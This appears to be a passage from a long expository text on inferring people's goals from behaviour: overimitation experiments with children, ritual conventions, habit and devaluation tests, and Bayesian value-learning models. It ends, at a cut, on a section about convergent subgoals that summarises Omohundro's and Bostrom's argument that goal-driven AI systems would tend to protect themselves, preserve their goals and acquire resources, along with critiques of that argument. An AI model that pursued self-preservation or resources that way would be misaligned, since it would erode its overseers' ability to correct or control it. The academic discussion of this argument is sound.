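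More knocking won't correct this, just as more evenings of watching couldn't separate the two motives for visiting the bakery. The observer can only reserve some prior probability for purposes that nobody has thought of. About a third of the adults who saw Tim in the empty space did something like this when they guessed that he was reaching for something overhead or trying to see past an obstacle that the video didn't show. They may have been right, but guessing at a purpose they couldn't see gave them little idea of what he would do next.

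## Copying unnecessary steps and the ritual stance

Someone who sees an action with no obvious use can copy it without guessing its purpose. Children often do this, even when they can see that the action is unnecessary. *‘Over-imitation’* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, defines overimitation as imitating actions that the observer can perceive to be causally unnecessary for the goal of the sequence. Infants who light a lamp with their foreheads are doing something slightly different, because that awkward action does light the lamp, whereas a child who overimitates could leave the step out and get the same result.

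Copying alone doesn't show how the child understood the step. The child may think it is needed, may want to be like the person who did it, or may see it as part of doing the activity properly. An observer could explain any useless step an adult takes in much the same ways.

### A puzzle box, opaque and clear

The experiment that started this research compared children with chimpanzees. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used two boxes, one opaque and one clear but otherwise identical. Each had a hole in the top, closed by a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. A demonstrator removed the bolt and poked a rod into the top hole, then opened the door and used the rod to pull a reward out through the front. A barrier inside the box stopped the rod in the top hole from reaching the reward,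 and anyone looking into the clear box could see this.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four watched the demonstration and then had three tries with each box. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
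|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step until they could see that it did nothing. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the step, and kept ignoring it when they could no longer see inside. The children copied it with both boxes. Copying was sensible with the opaque box because nobody could tell which steps mattered, so only copying with the clear box counts as overimitation.

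In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room. They still copied her, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid what they had done. The groups were small, but the contrast was large, and other researchers have since found overimitation in many groups of children. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites evidence that adults copy useless tool actions even more faithfully than preschoolers do.

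### Do children think the step works?

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the phenomenon and argued that it comes from a mistake about causes. In their view, children who see an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically treat each deliberate action as part of how the object works. This would usually help them, because it is hard to tell how most tools and devices work just by looking. It misleads them when an adult does something useless on purpose.

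If they are right, children should copy useless steps even when they are trying not to. The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. In one example, an adult tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. Children earned praise for saying that the feather was unnecessary. The adult then opened some largely transparent puzzle objects using both useful and useless steps, told each child to get the toy out "however you want", and left the room.

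Children who saw the adult open the objects took the useless steps much more often than 62 others who had the same training but did not see this. The odds of taking the step were 147 times as high for one object, and 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. Children who had been best at spotting silly steps in training copied as much as the rest.

However, when the adult needlessly turned a wire cage by an awkward handle close to its axis, 78% of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to do it. These children treated the turned cage as a subgoal and chose an efficient way to reach it.

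The copying also continued after the experimenter said the study was over and, apparently in a hurry, asked the children to check whether the toys were back inside. Copying became less common on one of the three objects but stayed well above the rate for children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, the adult warned 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them not to copy it. They copied about as often as the children who had received no warning.

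The most direct evidence that children copy useless steps because they wrongly think them necessary came from an experiment with an object in two halves. An adult took a useless step on one half and a useful step on the other. Children copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves, but when there was a gap between them, they took it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Lyons and colleagues argue that children couldn't believe one half affected the other across a gap. A general wish to copy or to please the adult should have had the same effect in both conditions. However, the comparison involved only 29 children, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

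Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) later found, in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, that children kept copying useless steps even when this made them lose a race against an orangutan puppet, but did not copy steps that looked unintentional. Hoehl and colleagues suggest another explanation for the copying, which is that the children thought everyone, including the orangutan, was supposed to open the box that way.

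Other results are harder to explain as a mistake about causes. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight very simple tasks with familiar objects. Sixty-two percent of the children copied an unnecessary step at least once, and older children copied more. Children who had copied a step rated it afterwards as sillier than children who had not. If they had copied it because they thought it worked, they should have rated it as more sensible.

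### Do children think the step is required?

Children might know that a step does nothing and still think they ought to do it. In soccer, carrying the ball into the goal by hand would often be easier, but it wouldn't count. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) proposed that children understand some useless steps as rules of this kind. They asked five-year-olds which of the actions they had just seen they would perform, and why. The children could easily explain the useful action. Many said they would also do the useless one, but that they didn't know why.

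Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, examined whether children object when somebody else leaves the step out, which would be a clearer sign of a norm. They tested 95 children aged three and five with three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which did nothing, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell.

Half the children first saw the bell ring. The adult then told them she was going to do something else, "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. The others heard only that she was going to ring the bells. After each child's first turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without. The bell rang both times.

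Every child copied the useless step in at least one game on the first turn, and all but one did so again after seeing that the puppet could manage without it, although copying was less common on the second turn. Children protested on 29% of the occasions when the puppet left the step out, and almost never when the puppet included it. About half of them protested at least once, mostly in words such as "you must do it like this". They protested more when the game was called "daxing". Five-year-olds usually also said that the puppet had played incorrectly when it skipped the step, but three-year-olds' answers showed no clear pattern.

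Keupp and colleagues separately analysed the protests that came after the bell had rung. By then, a child who thought the step was needed to ring the bell had no reason to protest, but a child who thought it was part of daxing still did. These protests were also more common in the daxing condition.

The overall rate of protest may be inflated, because the puppet had made mistakes in a warm-up to get the children used to correcting it. The warm-up can't explain why they objected only to the missing step, or why the name of the game mattered. But nearly all the children copied the step, and only about half ever objected when the puppet left it out. Some of those who didn't object may have been shy, and others may have copied the step for a reason other than norms. The experiment is therefore better evidence that norms explain some overimitation than that they explain all of it.

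### Do children want to be like the demonstrator?

Another explanation is affiliation. Children may copy a person to please them, be like them or share an activity with them. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011), which Hoehl and colleagues describe, children saw one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. One of the adults then left. Children copied the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them was still there. They had seen both methods succeed, so a mistaken belief that the steps were necessary can't explain the difference. A norm that applied to everyone should also have held after that adult left, although a child who has seen two accepted methods may reasonably use the one preferred by whoever is in the room.

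Affiliation doesn't easily explain the protests against the puppet. A child who wants to be like an adult has no obvious reason to care whether a puppet acts like the adult too. An explanation based on affiliation would have to add that children think the adult wants everybody to copy her and that they should enforce this, which is close to saying that children see copying her as a norm.

Children also copy people they have little reason to want to be like. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children imitated helpful and unhelpful adults equally at first, and preferred the helpful ones only after learning there was more than one way to do the task. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports overimitation by children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had not interacted with the person they copied.

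### Why the experiments disagree

The findings are easier to reconcile if several motives lead to the same behaviour and the situation affects which one matters most. Children in the experiment with the two-part object did not copy a step across a gap, but those who watched the daxing readily copied a step on a detached box. The first group were alone, and the experimenter had trained them to regard extra steps as silly. The second group had an adult in the room, though she was turned away, and half of them had heard a name for the activity. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that when there is little social pressure, children tend to leave out steps that could not possibly work, but that they often copy these steps when there is more.

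Children's prior knowledge also affects how much they copy. In a study by Schleihauf and colleagues (2018), five-year-olds first saw someone open a box efficiently and then saw someone else add useless steps. A few copied these steps, but as a group they performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. In another study, children who had first explored a box themselves later copied fewer useless steps than children who had first watched a puppet use it. Both results suggest that copying is partly due to uncertainty about causes. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* also reported that six- and seven-year-olds copied an inefficient method more when they couldn't see how the box worked, and more when they knew that somebody had taught the demonstrator. Four- and five-year-olds did not show these effects.

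Researchers still disagree about how much each motive contributes outside the laboratory. A child invited to play with a strange box may think she is supposed to show that she was paying attention. When McGuigan and Robertson (2015) told children that the experiment was over, most of those who had been overimitating switched to the efficient method, unlike the children who checked for missing toys in the study by Lyons and colleagues. Children also differ in ways that none of the three explanations obviously predicts. For example, *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did across cultures.

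### How a learner can weigh the evidence

Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, give a Bayesian account of the causal part of the problem. They propose that children work out which steps were needed by combining statistical evidence about which sequences of actions produced the effect with pedagogical evidence about whether the demonstrator knows how the object works and is trying to teach. They found that both kinds of evidence influenced what children copied. Children were more likely to copy a whole sequence from a knowledgeable teacher than from someone who didn't know how the toy worked, even when the sequences and results were the same.

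As an example of statistical evidence, suppose an adult taps a toy, squeezes it and pulls a ring, and the toy plays music. Any of the three actions might matter. If the adult later shakes the toy, squeezes it and pulls the ring, and it plays again, the tap was apparently unnecessary. The simplest explanation is that squeezing and pulling are enough. A child who reasons this way can do just those two actions, even though she has never seen anyone do them alone. If the adult had performed the same three actions every time, the results would not have shown which ones mattered.

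Teaching adds evidence because a teacher chooses what to show. Suppose that a child thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the tap is needed. A teacher who knows the toy will always tap if it is needed. If it isn't, she might still do so one time in ten. After a single demonstration, the probability that the tap is needed is:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

Now suppose the adult has never seen the toy and is trying things out. She might tap it half the time whether or not tapping is needed. If her attempt succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the tap is needed stays at 0.2. The child sees the same actions and result in both cases, but should copy the tap from the teacher and can more safely leave it out after watching the novice.

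This calculation explains overimitation less easily when the box is transparent. If the child can see that the tap does nothing, the initial probability that it is needed might be 0.01, and the teacher's demonstration raises it to only about 0.09. But the child can also consider the possibility that the tap is part of the activity, as turning the clock hand was part of daxing. Suppose the prior probability of this is 0.1, leaving 0.89 for the tap being neither needed nor part of the activity. A teacher would always include a step that was part of the activity. After one demonstration, the probabilities are about 0.50 that the tap is part of the activity, 0.45 that it is neither and 0.05 that it is causally necessary. Seeing a puppet get the music without tapping would rule out causal necessity but leave the relative odds of the other two possibilities unchanged.

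The child infers an extra goal, as observers did when they saw unexplained detours in the mazes. This goal is to do the activity in a certain way, and it may apply to her too.

Evidence on whether children give teachers this much weight is mixed. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments in which five-year-olds copied useless steps just as often from a stranger who ignored the children as from an adult who spoke to them. How the adults behaved mattered later, when a second adult demonstrated the efficient method. Children dropped the useless steps if this adult spoke to them. If she ignored them, children whose first demonstrator had spoken to them kept using the useless steps. In another study, it made little difference whether the demonstrator claimed to know the task. Children may assume that any adult who confidently handles an unfamiliar object knows what she is doing.

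### The ritual stance

Some unnecessary steps are hard to mistake for causes. For example, people who clink glasses before drinking don't think it improves the wine. Herrmann and colleagues (2013) distinguish two ways of interpreting an action. An observer taking an instrumental stance looks for a reason in physical causation, while one taking a ritual stance looks for a reason in cultural convention.

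Proponents of this account call an action "causally opaque" if no physical reason for it is available, even to someone who can see everything. For example, tapping a table with a stick before opening a box is causally opaque even if the box is transparent. The term doesn't refer to a hidden mechanism, as "opaque" does in the experiments with opaque boxes. Causal opacity is one cue for taking a ritual stance. Others are repetition, redundancy and little variation in how the action is performed.

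Wording can also encourage one stance or the other. Herrmann and colleagues, and later Legare and colleagues (2015), presented actions to children either as a convention or as a way of getting a result. Children copied more faithfully when the wording suggested a convention. Watson-Jones and colleagues (2014) found that preschoolers also copied more faithfully when the objects ended up exactly as they had started, leaving no visible result to explain the actions.

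Children also copy more faithfully after seeing several people do the same thing. A useless action may be a quirk if one person does it, but that explanation is unlikely when several people do it in exactly the same way.

Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) studied what adults conclude about the objects involved. Participants watched videos in which someone handled objects either in an ordinary way or with ritual-like actions that had no apparent physical purpose. They judged that the ritual had not physically changed the objects, but rated those objects as more special and more desirable. They therefore gave the actions some significance without mistaking their physical effects, although ratings given after a short video don't show that they thought anyone was obliged to perform the ritual.

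Much the same evidence can lead an observer to infer a movement-based goal or to take a ritual stance. Many adults who saw the animated character Tim move in an empty space took the movements themselves to be his goal. An observer could also conclude that people in Tim's community always greet an empty room that way. Watching only Tim won't show which explanation is right, because both predict that he will repeat the movements. If the movements are a convention, though, other people should make them too and may object if someone doesn't.

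Participants may also see a ritual as useful. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of cargo cults in Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations modelled on those of the European colonisers. The members said they hoped to persuade their ancestors to send them goods. An outsider who saw the building only as a convention would miss that the participants regarded it as a means of getting those goods.

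### Helping someone who takes a useless step

Suppose the woman in the bakery example brings her loaf home and, before cutting it, traces a cross on the underside with the tip of her knife. This does nothing to the bread. She could be doing it for any of several reasons, and what someone who offers to slice the bread for her should do depends on which reason it is.

| Why she traces the cross | What an observer might see | What a helper should do |
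|---|---|---|
| She thinks it keeps the bread fresh | She stops once she is convinced that it doesn't | Tell her, and leave the step out if she agrees |
| It makes her feel closer to her mother, or pleases her | She does it when her mother is at the table, but not among strangers | Let her do it herself when it matters to them |
| She thinks that bread ought to be treated this way | She does it alone too, and minds if others don't | Respect the rule, and find out who has to follow it |
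| She enjoys it | She does it alone, and doesn't mind what others do | Leave it to her |

If she wants to please her mother, tracing the cross is an efficient means, since it takes two seconds. An observer can recognise this only if the model includes her mother's reaction as well as the loaf and the supper. Even then, a helper can't always trace the cross for her. If her mother is pleased because her daughter remembers the custom, a cross traced by someone else won't have the same effect.

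A person may follow a norm as a means, to avoid a reproach, or as an end, because she thinks it is right whether or not anyone notices. Seeing what she does alone helps to distinguish these motives, but it isn't conclusive, because the children who overimitated in empty rooms may have cared about doing the task properly or may have believed that the step was necessary. The helper also has to know what the norm requires. If it requires only that somebody mark the loaf, the helper can do it, but if it requires the person who cuts the loaf to mark it, the helper can do it only when also doing the cutting.

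The mistake about freshness is the only case in the table where the helper can help by removing the step, and even there the helper should be careful. Telling her once may not be enough, since many children went on copying a step after seeing someone succeed without it. The helper may also be the one who is mistaken. Hoehl and colleagues mention an early suggestion that overimitation is a rule of thumb for a world in which people often can't see why a technique works. Someone who follows this rule may be unsure whether the step matters, rather than mistaken about it, and keep it because that is easier than finding out.

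Asking someone why she performs a step may not reveal its purpose, because she may not know. Many of the five-year-olds in the study by Kenward and colleagues intended to perform the useless action but couldn't say why. An adult may be able to explain a step she learned by copying, but she could have made up the explanation.

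## Habits that look like goals

People can keep taking a step out of habit after it has stopped serving any of their goals. Suppose the woman in the bakery example did go there to buy bread for her mother, every working day for three years, and that her mother has now moved to another city. The woman doesn't eat bread herself. On Monday she leaves the office thinking about a meeting, turns left at the usual corner, and is standing in the queue before she remembers that her mother has moved.

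### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists test for habit by devaluing the outcome of an action and watching whether the action continues. Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever available, the experimenter either lets the rat eat its fill of the pellets or makes it ill after it eats them. When the rat gets the lever back, it should press less if it knows that pressing produces pellets and can judge that it no longer wants them.

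When rats no longer want the food they were trained to press a lever for, those with moderate training press less, but those with extensive training keep pressing, and researchers call this pressing a habit. The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that received an unwanted pellet could learn from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, set out a common explanation. A planner works out the value of an action from a model of what the action leads to. The habit system only stores how rewarding each action has been in each situation. A standard rule for updating the stored value H is:

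H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [r − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that follows action a in state s, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule contains no term for bread or for the woman's mother. When her mother moves away, the planned value of turning left drops at once, but the stored value drops only as she makes trips that bring her no reward. With α at 0.1, the stored value halves after about seven such trips. But the habit system saves her the effort of working out what to do each evening.

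If a rat or person continues an action after its outcome has been devalued, they were not acting for that outcome, though they may have been acting for a different one. A rat in a cage has few other reasons to press a lever, but people have many, which has made the human experiments hard to interpret.

### Evidence from people

In the best-known human example, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much whether it was stale or fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn too. In a meeting room, without the usual cues, people with the habit also ate less when the popcorn was stale. But the researchers measured a habit that people already had, and people who always eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from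 others in other ways, so creating a habit by repetition would be a stronger test.

In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues could not repeat the result, and they describe five failed attempts to strengthen habits by training. In one, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one side. Responses to the signal for that side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other. Practising with each signal 33 times instead of twice did not reliably reduce the fall. Another attempt closely followed Tricomi's procedure. Participants who trained for three days pressed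 the keys an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one day, but both groups adjusted to the loss of value to a similar degree.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training can add little.

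Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) think that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so they may have been saving some for later, or pressing out of boredom. The researchers therefore used money instead. They had 107 students earn gold bars and diamonds of equal value, then told them that gold would now reduce their earnings. Of these students, 71 clearly responded less for gold, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. The share who clearly cut back was 56% in the group with one day of training and 77% in the group with three, the opposite of what one would expect if training had built a habit.

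Students who saw less difference in appeal between the two outcomes also adjusted less (correlation 0.32), and the data from Pool and Gera showed a similar but weaker relationship. Researchers who had assumed that the food was worthless could therefore have mistaken a goal for a habit, because some participants still had a use for it, though the correlations are too small to show that every apparent habit was a hidden goal. An observer could make the same mistake about the woman at the bakery without knowing that she now takes the loaf to a neighbour.

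Other methods have not produced the missing effect either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that habits did not show up in a test where responding comes to prevent the reward instead of producing it. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made responses feel more automatic but did not make people more likely to continue them after the outcome changed. A measurable habit may take weeks or months to build, which is longer than a laboratory study of a few days allows.

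Time to think also matters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same people responded habitually when they had to react very quickly and followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. So the failures suggest that an attentive person can usually override a habit, at least in a simple task, not that people lack habits.

### How much of daily life is habitual?

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. The researchers distinguished between habit that starts an action, as when a street corner prompts the woman to turn left, and habit that helps someone carry it out smoothly, as when she walks the route without thinking about it. Participants reported that habit started 65% of their actions and helped them carry out 88%, and that 76% were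 in line with their intentions.

The University of Surrey's press release about the study, *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), reports that 46% of actions were both started by habit and in line with intentions. Habit started about another 19%, or one action in five, without a matching intention. An observer who assumes that people plan everything will often predict the 46% correctly, because the habit leads to the same action as a plan would. The observer's mistake about why people acted will show only when habit and intention would lead to different actions.

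These figures depend on people recognising their own habits, which they may not do well. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping behaviour in 809 adults and coffee drinking in 112 students. They found a substantial gap between what drove people's behaviour and what people thought drove it. People underestimated the role of habit and overestimated the role of inner states such as mood. If the woman's colleagues ask why she still goes to the bakery, she may sincerely reply that she felt like it. A value learner that treats her answer as accurate will record the same false desire it might have inferred from her walk.

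### How habit misleads inverse planning

Suppose an observer knows that nobody needs the bread any more, and considers three explanations for the woman's route: she may want only to get home (prior probability 0.85), she may like the bakery (0.05), or she may be acting out of habit (0.10). As in the earlier calculation, the detour adds three steps and β is 1. The detour is therefore about 20 times less probable if she only wants to get home than if she likes the bakery or is acting out of habit, and it is equally probable under those two explanations.

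After three evenings, the probability that she likes the bakery is 0.33, and the probability that she detours out of habit is 0.67. Further detours will not change these odds. The standard models leave habit out of the hypothesis space, and without it the same three evenings raise the probability that she likes the bakery to 0.998. The calculation is correct, but it omits the explanation that was twice as probable, so the observer becomes nearly certain of a desire she probably doesn't have.

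Lowering β to allow for more random error doesn't solve the problem, because a habit, like the man's stiff shoulder, produces the same deviation every time.

A programmer might instead assume that each evening there is a 50% chance that she goes to the bakery out of habit, regardless of what she wants. A single detour's likelihood ratio between liking the bakery and wanting only to get home then falls from 20 to about 1.9. But the ratios still multiply, so ten detours favour liking by more than 600 to 1. The programmer has treated habit as independent from one evening to the next, although one strong habit could explain all ten detours. The model has to carry the habit over between evenings, as the subgoal model in the maze experiments carries a subgoal over between paths.

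An observer can still learn something from a habit about what the person wanted in the past. Gershman and colleagues point out that, with enough experience in a stable environment, habits tend towards actions that bring reward. The woman's habit is good evidence that going to the bakery was worthwhile for her at some time in the last three years, but poor evidence that she will want to go next year.

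### Do people allow for habit in others?

Gershman and colleagues tested whether adults allow for habit when predicting what an agent will do. In their first experiment, 264 people recruited online saw an agent travel between work and home on a simple map. Some saw the agent take the shorter of two routes twice, and others saw it do so eight times. Then a new shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the agent would use the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

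So repetition made some difference, but observers still mostly expected planning. They may have expected more planning than people actually do. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available.

The researchers then told the observers that the agent had in fact ignored the shortcut, and asked why. Of those who had seen two trips, 43% used words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot", as did 57% of those who had seen eight. The observers seemed to think of habit more readily when explaining odd behavior than when predicting it. These percentages may be too high, because the count also included words such as "always" and "familiar", which could describe a route that someone prefers.

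Two follow-ups asked people how likely a commuter called Bob was to miss the shortcut after taking a route for between 5 and 100 days. The 51 people whose instructions mentioned that Bob might have formed a habit put the chance at about 0.3 after five days, rising to a ceiling of around 0.5. Another 33 people had instructions that did not use the word "habit", and their predictions hardly depended on the number of days. The average correlation was 0.57 in the first group and 0.06 in the second.

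People thought of habit much more readily when the action was short. In another story, a man starting a new job learns that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In the second case, people leaned towards expecting the mistake despite the warning.

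Other participants learned that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague, and chose between three explanations:

| Why did he turn it anticlockwise? | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to it | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

Haste and distraction also affected people's predictions, as they affect real habits. When the man's knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first. People expected more mistakes when he was preoccupied with a meeting.

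In most of these experiments, people knew the agent's goal and had to predict what he would do. Only the question about the trapped colleague came close to asking them to infer a goal from an action, and even there the researchers supplied the man's history with doorknobs and offered habit as one of the answers. The results are good evidence that adults can use the idea of habit when they have the relevant history. But they often don't think of habit on their own when considering walks home, so a value learner that copied their judgements would probably miss some habits too.

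### Learners that expect imperfect agents

A learner can avoid attributing to people some desires they don't have if its planner model allows for the fact that people don't always carry out their plans. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the Bayesian approach to agents with mistaken goals, plans and actions. With such a model, an observer can explain why someone locked herself out of her house without concluding that she wanted to be outside.

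Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied how to infer the preferences of people who hold false beliefs or choose inconsistently over time. Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. He may prefer doughnuts, he may wrongly believe that the café is closed, or he may have given in to temptation. Their algorithm infers his preferences together with his beliefs and his tendency to give in.

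The model of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay according to:

present value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Let k be 1, and suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and the café meal, one step further on, is worth 15. Five steps from the shop, the doughnut has a present value of 1.67 and the meal 2.14, so the man plans to eat at the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal 7.5, so he goes in. If he foresees this, he may take a longer street that avoids the shop. An observer who considers only planners whose plans don't change as they get closer could take the stop at the shop as proof that he prefers doughnuts, and the detour as a sign that he wants something on the longer street.

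Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains such choices by two decision systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slower and deliberate. System 2 makes the final choice, but it pays a cost for overruling system 1:

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards to the two systems, a* is the action system 1 prefers, and ψ (psi) sets the penalty for self-control. In Peysakhovich's example, someone on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, and the smoothie gives them 0 and 1. The smoothie is then worth 1 − ψ overall and the doughnut −1. The person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

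If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the limit rises, because system 1 discounts the future more heavily than system 2 does. With Peysakhovich's later settings, where a reward delayed by one step keeps 0.6 of its value for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit is 3.3. A person with ψ at 3 would eat a doughnut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich then placed simulated agents of this kind in a small grid with a doughnut and a smoothie, and set ψ at 5. Agents that started in the far corner walked round the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but those that started close to the doughnut ate it. He gave three learners 50 paths from every starting square, along with the true discount rates. The learner that assumed a rational planner inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, since a rational planner would have no other reason to eat one when nearby. A helper relying on that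 inference would offer a doughnut to someone trying to avoid them.

The other two learners assumed two systems. One assumed that system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and the other assumed no foresight. Each recovered the right preferences when its assumptions matched the agents. When Peysakhovich swapped the data, the learner that assumed no foresight got the preferences wrong, but the one that assumed foresight still ranked them correctly. A slightly wrong model of human weakness can therefore mislead a learner as badly as assuming perfect rationality does.

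These learners also need a good deal of information that the paths don't supply. Evans and colleagues had to specify the form of discounting and the false beliefs a person might hold. Peysakhovich had to specify how the two systems interact, and he assumed that system 2's reward is what the person truly wants. That seems reasonable for a dieter who regrets every doughnut, but less so for someone whose system 2 has absorbed a joyless idea of healthy eating. More data on what she eats wouldn't settle which system's reward reflects what she truly wants.

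Peysakhovich's system 1 also lacks habits in the sense of the devaluation test, because both of his systems plan ahead from fixed rewards. If someone made the doughnut tasteless and updated its reward, system 1 would immediately stop favoring it, whereas a person acting from habit would still reach for the box. He acknowledges that the real system 1 probably learns from repeated reward, and leaves this for future work. To account for habit, a learner would need a record of what people did before circumstances changed, since people with the same desires but different histories can act differently.

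### Habits that choose goals

Cushman and Morris (2015) argue that people can choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it, so a flexible route doesn't rule out habit. If roadworks close the woman's usual street and she finds an efficient way round to the bakery, she may have planned the route but chosen the bakery by habit. In their experiments, a past reward made people more likely to pursue the same goal again, even when they had to take a different action to reach it.

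Leaving work might therefore trigger the goal "go to the bakery" without the woman asking herself whether she needs bread, and she would then plan her route as carefully as ever. This is compatible with the figures from Rebar and colleagues, in which people started exercise by habit more often than other actions, but carried it out by habit less often. Someone may put on her running shoes every day at six without deciding to, and still have to pay attention to the run.

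Habitual goals weaken the cue of an agent reaching the same place from different starting points. The cue would still show that the woman intends to reach the bakery, but her intention would no longer be good evidence that she wants anything there. A simple habit of turning left at one corner would not bring her to the bakery from a dentist on the other side of town, but a habitual goal of going there might, if finishing an appointment feels enough like leaving work to trigger it.

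### When a means becomes an end

The woman may also have come to love the place. She first went for her mother's sake, but after three years she knows the baker's children by name and looks forward to the smell of the ovens. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for the way a motive can become independent of its original purpose. One of his examples was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and now longs for the sea, although he no longer needs the money.

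Devaluing the bread doesn't distinguish a habit from a new final goal, because in either case the woman will keep going to the bakery after her mother has left. A learner that concludes she values the visits for themselves may be mistaking a habit for a goal. It can learn more by watching what she does when something interrupts her routine than by counting further visits. If a friend reminds her at the corner that she no longer needs bread, she will probably walk straight home if she was acting out of habit. If she has grown fond of the bakery, she already knows she doesn't need bread and will turn left anyway.

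Knowing how a practice began can therefore mislead a learner as well as help it. Suppose a learner starts out certain that the visits are only a means, but each month there is a 2% chance that they become an end. After three years, the chance that they have is about 52%. A learner that never revised its first conclusion would cancel the visits on the day her mother moved, perhaps just when she had most reason to want the company.

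## Subgoals that serve almost any final goal

A convergent subgoal is one that helps with a wide range of final goals. The woman in the bakery example might buy a loaf before deciding whether to use it for supper, for guests or for tomorrow's sandwiches. An observer can then be fairly sure that the loaf is a means without knowing what it is for. Money is a more extreme case because it helps with many more ends.

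The idea comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in 2012 and called these subgoals convergent, meaning that achieving one makes an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

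Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguish this argument's claim that something would be useful to have from its claim that agents will try to get it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help someone pursue their ends, but they may still not try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. An observer who sees someone saving money needs to know how likely people with each goal are to save, which depends on what they would have to give up as well as on what the money could do for them.

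### What the formal results show

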